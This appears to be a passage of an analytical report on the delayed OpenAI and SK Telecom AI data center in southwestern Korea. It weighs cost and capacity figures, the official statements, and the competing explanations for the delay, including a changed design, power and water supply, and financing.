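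SK Telecom plans "over 2GW" in the southeast, including Ulsan, and another 1 GW in the southwest. That makes a little over 3 GW of the 5 GW planned for the first phase, and the company didn't explain where the rest would go.

Jung's cost figures suggest that "over 2GW" means about 2 GW, though it could mean closer to 4 GW. Two days before the announcement, he put the southeastern investment at about 140 trillion won, enough for 2 GW at SK Telecom's rate. He also gave a national total of more than 350 trillion won, enough for 5 GW at the same rate. Subtracting 140 trillion for the southeast and 70 trillion for the southwest leaves about 140 trillion won, or about 2 GW, with no region specified.

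서 reported that Jung's total of 350 trillion won would pay for all 15 GW, but at 70 trillion won per GW, 15 GW would cost 1,050 trillion won. 서 also reported that SK would need 300,000 GPUs. At Ulsan's ratio of GPUs to power, 5 GW would hold about 3 million GPUs, so the reported figure is probably missing a zero.

The government's programme includes 8.4 GW by 2029, and *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) gives its longer-term total as 18.4 GW. That equals SK's 15 GW plus GS's 2.4 GW and Naver's 1 GW, both pledged for 2029. If the government reached its total this way, all the growth after 2029 depends on SK.

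SK Telecom named only AWS and NVIDIA as partners in the July announcement. It didn't mention OpenAI, either as a customer for the southwestern 1 GW or as a partner elsewhere. The 20 MW site would equal 2% of the 1 GW and could be its first part or an addition to it.

The July plan's failure to name OpenAI doesn't show that SK Telecom had dropped the company, because SK Telecom's November 2025 announcement cited the memorandum for the southwest without naming OpenAI either. But the July plan isn't progress on the OpenAI site, and a newspaper report that SK is building 1 GW in Jeolla would not mean that OpenAI had agreed to use any of it. SK Telecom said it still had to work out, among other things, site selection, power supply and anchor tenants, which are large customers whose long-term contracts help a developer to borrow. It expects the rest of the money to come from its own funds, strategic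 partners and project financing, in which lenders rely mainly on the project's future income.

The plans have grown since July. In October 2026, Jeong shared a plan within the company to add another 5 GW overseas, probably starting in Japan, which would bring the total to 20 GW by 2035, according to 박 (2026), in *SK텔레콤, 해외 5GW AIDC 추가 확보 나선다…아시아 AI 인프라 허브로*.

### What SK Hyper can pay for

SK Hyper has a budget of 750 billion won through 2030. At 70 trillion won per GW, that would pay for less than 11 MW of data center capacity, including GPUs, or about half of OpenAI's 20 MW. The budget is 0.2% of the 350 trillion won that Jung mentioned.

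The small budget fits SK Hyper's job, which is to prepare sites, grid connections and customers so that others will finance the data centers. SK Telecom has also partnered with the equipment maker Hyosung Heavy Industries, partly to secure equipment for the 345-kilovolt substations that very large data centers need, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*.

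SK Hyper could plausibly pay for the OpenAI site's land and grid connection, but the money for the GPUs would have to come from elsewhere. Jeong said in August 2026 that talks with global technology companies were already under way, but he didn't name the companies.

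## The construction schedule and the reasons given for the delay

Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in February 2026 that construction would start in March. It did not, and OpenAI and SK have given no new date. As of early December 2026, they had not announced a contract, joint venture, permit, groundbreaking or cancellation.

### The statements by date

OpenAI sounded confident in December 2025. According to 매일경제's *OpenAI's Stargate initiative on track with Korea's Samsung, SK*, Kim Kyoung-hoon of OpenAI Korea told reporters that the company was running two Stargate projects in the country. He also said the Stargate headquarters team had visited Seoul that week to meet Samsung and SK, but he gave no investment details. Statements grew more cautious over the following year, except for Bae's.

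| Date | Speaker | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI Korea | Two Stargate projects under way | 매일경제 |
| 11 February 2026 | Science Minister Bae | Building to start in March | Kim and Jin |
| 11 February 2026 | SK Telecom | Start date still under review | Kim and Jin |
| 11 February 2026 | OpenAI official | Start date hard to confirm | The Asia Business Daily |
| 17 April 2026 | South Jeolla and Jangseong | SK still weighing two sites | Asia Business Daily |
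| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI Korea | Taking longer than expected, talks continuing | 안 |

An official at Bae's ministry was less certain than he was, telling The Asia Business Daily in February that the data centers were "only at the first step" and had no concrete administrative support yet. The newspaper still included the March groundbreaking in its headline.

SK Telecom's answer was more reliable, since the company would have had to do much of the work. Bae was probably repeating a target he had heard from the companies. A March start would have required a site, and SK was still comparing Haenam and Jangseong in mid-April. Asia Business Daily's April report included a photograph of a groundbreaking in Jangseong, but that was for the Pine Data Center, a different project.

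### Altman's visit

Sam Altman arrived in Seoul on 30 October 2026, his first visit in a year. He had planned to come in June to see Samsung and the internet companies Naver and Kakao, but that trip was postponed, according to *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026).

On 31 October, Sam Altman had lunch with Chey Tae-won and executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom. The data center probably came up, since SK Telecom was there, but the participants did not disclose what they discussed, and *최태원 SK 회장, 샘 올트먼과 오찬…AI 협력 확대 주목* (권, 2026) raises it only as a possibility. In describing the trip, Jie instead emphasized OpenAI's need for memory chips and for money to build its infrastructure.

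The visit produced no known result for the data center. ZDNet Korea reported that talks were expected to speed up, and eight days later Newsway reported that they were still going on. The delay doesn't seem to come from a lack of contact between Chey and Altman, who had also met in July at an AI summit in San Francisco.

### OpenAI's explanation

Kim Kyoung-hoon gave OpenAI's reason for the delay at his September press conference. He said AI had advanced so quickly that the data center OpenAI now needed was somewhat different from the one it had pictured in October 2025, and the partners were taking time to adjust the plan. According to 안's transcript, he also said that he would have liked to announce more on the Korean office's first anniversary but it was too early, and that he hoped to have good news soon.

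This is plausible, since a building designed for one generation of GPUs may not suit the next. OpenAI's Korean business had also changed. *Enterprise ChatGPT Use Surges 28-Fold in a Year* (Shin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, had about 28 times as many users in late August as a year earlier.

The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI because nobody is blamed for the delay. OpenAI wants memory from SK hynix and has little reason to complain publicly about SK. The explanation is also vague, because Kim did not say whether the new design was larger, used different chips or served another purpose.

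The Electronic Times reported in March that SK had proposed sites and was waiting for OpenAI's opinion. This is consistent with OpenAI already rethinking what it needed, which would have made it hard to choose a site.

### The reported shortage of power and water

The trade publication Datacenter Dynamics gave a different account in the same week as Kim's press conference. Citing South Korean media, it reported that the project had stalled because the companies could not find a site with enough power and water, an explanation that came from unnamed sources. SK reportedly said there had been no progress since the signing, while OpenAI would say only that the project was "under discussion". ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) relayed all this in Russian without naming the original Korean outlet.

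The version relayed by ServerNews contains at least one error. It places both planned data centers in the southwest, but Son had reported that Samsung's would be in Pohang, in the southeast. So it is unclear whether the missing power and water concerned SK's site, Samsung's or both.

SK's reported statement of "no progress" also seems loosely worded, because SK had since discussed the project with the governor of South Jeolla and proposed sites to OpenAI. SK may have meant that the parties had signed nothing further, which would be compatible with Kim's statement that they were still talking.

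The shortage itself is hard to believe for a 20 MW data center. Suppose its cooling system evaporates two litres of water for every kilowatt-hour of electricity, a fairly ordinary rate for evaporative cooling:

20,000 kW × 24 hours × 2 litres per kWh = 960,000 litres a day

That is 960 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the 650,000 tonnes a day planned for the region's chip plants. The power demand would also be modest. Work on the National AI Computing Center, which is four times as large, began before the company building it had secured power and water.

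SK is willing to take a similar risk on a much larger scale. In October 2026 Chey said that SK would start building its chip plants in Honam even if their power and water supplies came late, according to Edaily. Memory chips have buyers waiting, but a data center for OpenAI has no contract, so SK has much less reason to start building one before securing electricity.

### Whether a larger design would explain both

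The two explanations are compatible, since a larger design could have made sites that were adequate in October 2025 inadequate. At 200 MW, ten times the original size, the same cooling system would use 9,600 tonnes of water a day, more than the Google data center that met opposition in Uruguay. Connecting a data center of that size to the grid in Jangseong might also be difficult, especially with another developer seeking 200 MW in the same county.

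A larger design could also lose its exemption from the grid impact assessment. The government's draft decree would limit the AI data center act's exemption to 50 MW, according to *Korea's 50 MW grid pass for AI data centres* (Sean, 2026). OpenAI could therefore more than double the original 20 MW plan and still qualify. At the 2 kW per GPU planned for Naver's Sejong site, 50 MW would be enough for about 25,000 GPUs. Anything bigger would need a review, though the fast track introduced in November might shorten it.

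This exemption is too recent to explain the first year of delay, and it would not create any grid capacity.

But neither OpenAI nor SK has said that the design got larger. OpenAI may want denser racks in a building with the same total power, which would change the building but not necessarily the site. Some cooling systems use very little water, though they usually need more electricity. In that case, the design and the site would be separate problems.

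On the present evidence, OpenAI's unsettled requirements explain more of the delay than a regional shortage of power or water does. They explain both why no site has been announced and why there is no contract, and an OpenAI representative described them on the record. A shortage may have added to the delay, particularly if the project grew.

### Whether money is holding it up

No published account links the delay to financing. Jie wrote that Altman came to Korea needing billions for infrastructure, but this referred to OpenAI's overall spending.

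In April 2026 OpenAI paused another Stargate project, Stargate UK, over costs and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy prices allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the decision came amid a wider effort to rein in spending before a stock market listing. OpenAI announced that pause but has made no such announcement about Korea. The British case shows that OpenAI will hold back a foreign project when the terms are unfavorable, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so in Korea.

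Delays are common in the United States too. In *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, 정 (2026) reported in October, citing the Financial Times, that at least 47 large data center projects there had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval that year, and that power and permit problems had held up some of OpenAI's Stargate sites.

SK has its own reason to keep the talks alive. South Korea has announced far more data centers than it has found customers for, so a customer as well known as OpenAI would be worth waiting for, even at 20 MW. Only about 12% of some 20 GW of announced capacity, or about 2.4 GW, had specific, confirmed demand, according to an analysis reported by 김 (2026) in *550조 쏟아붓는 AI 데이터센터, 고객은 어디에?*.

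### What went ahead in Malaysia and Gumi

On 8 September 2026, the day before Kim's press conference, the Australian company Firmus announced a multi-year agreement to supply OpenAI with dedicated computing capacity from two sites in Malaysia. The deal took Firmus's total contracted capacity across all customers past 900 MW, according to W.Media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026). Firmus did not disclose the financial terms.

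The agreement with Firmus shows that OpenAI was still buying capacity in Asia while the Korean project waited. Malaysia may have been easier because Firmus develops the sites and OpenAI only has to buy the computing. In Korea, the partners had yet to settle who would own the data center and what would go into it.

The Malaysian alternative is still unfinished, however. Only two of Firmus's seven sites were operating, one in Australia and one in Singapore, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just anchored an Australian company's Malaysian data centres*. Firmus was about to meet investors ahead of a stock market listing, but by October it was among the firms that had postponed or shelved their listings, 정 reported. OpenAI has not described the Malaysian capacity as a replacement for Korea's.

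Choi Kyung-jin, a professor at Gachon University, however, urged Korea to finish its planned data centers on time while construction in the United States is slow, because Malaysia and Japan are close behind, according to *"美 데이터센터 멈춰 설 때"…韓 기회 잡을까* (심, 2026).

Samsung SDS, OpenAI's partner in the other half of Stargate Korea, has meanwhile started building a data center in Gumi. This project is easy to confuse with the one in Pohang because both cities are in North Gyeongsang Province. Nam (2026), in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*, reported that work began on 2 November on a 60 MW facility that could later grow to 120 MW. Samsung SDS expects to finish it by the end of 2028.

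Nam mentions no link to OpenAI. The Gumi center will serve Samsung companies, especially their work on robots for manufacturing, as well as outside customers. It will also rent space to customers who bring their own GPUs, so OpenAI could in principle become a tenant. Until it does, Gumi doesn't count as progress on Stargate Korea.

Samsung SDS's project in Gumi is more useful for comparing speed and cost. The company signed a memorandum with the province and city in January 2026, received the city's approval in late August and broke ground about two months later. OpenAI and SK had not announced a site 13 months after signing their memorandum. Samsung SDS had a simpler task because it could decide alone what to build.

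Its announced investment is 427.3 billion won, or about 7 billion won per megawatt if it covers the first 60 MW. That is a tenth of SK Telecom's per-megawatt estimate for a fully equipped AI data center, so the budget probably excludes most of the GPUs. At the same rate, a 20 MW building would cost about 142 billion won, which SK Hyper could cover with its 750 billion won. If money is a problem in Jeolla, the cost of the GPUs is a more likely cause than the cost of the building.

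### Processing Korean requests without the new site

OpenAI may be able to meet one of its main needs in Korea, storing customers' data in the country, without the southwestern data center. It already offers this service, called "data residency," to Korean companies, universities and developers. GPUs overseas may still process their requests.

OpenAI now plans to add "inference residency", under which GPUs in Korea would also run its models. Kim Kyoung-hoon said in September that OpenAI was talking to several partners that could provide the GPUs and the cloud systems to run them. According to Shin, Kim expected one partner to set aside part of its next batch of GPUs for OpenAI. OpenAI could then begin the service in a data center that someone else had already built or planned.

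OpenAI intends to offer the service to any business that wants it. Demand is uncertain because customers will have to decide whether keeping the processing in Korea is worth the cost. Kim also said he expected Korean cloud companies to host OpenAI's models one day, which would give OpenAI another way to expand without building data centers.

These talks weaken the case for the southwestern site, because a 20 MW center would probably be best at answering users' requests. The site could still be useful, since a share of another company's GPUs could prove too small if Korean use keeps growing, and renting them would not give OpenAI and SK Telecom a place to test the data center technology they agreed to develop. Kim did not name the partners, so SK Telecom could be among them. If so, it could win OpenAI as a customer before the two companies agree on a building in Jeolla.
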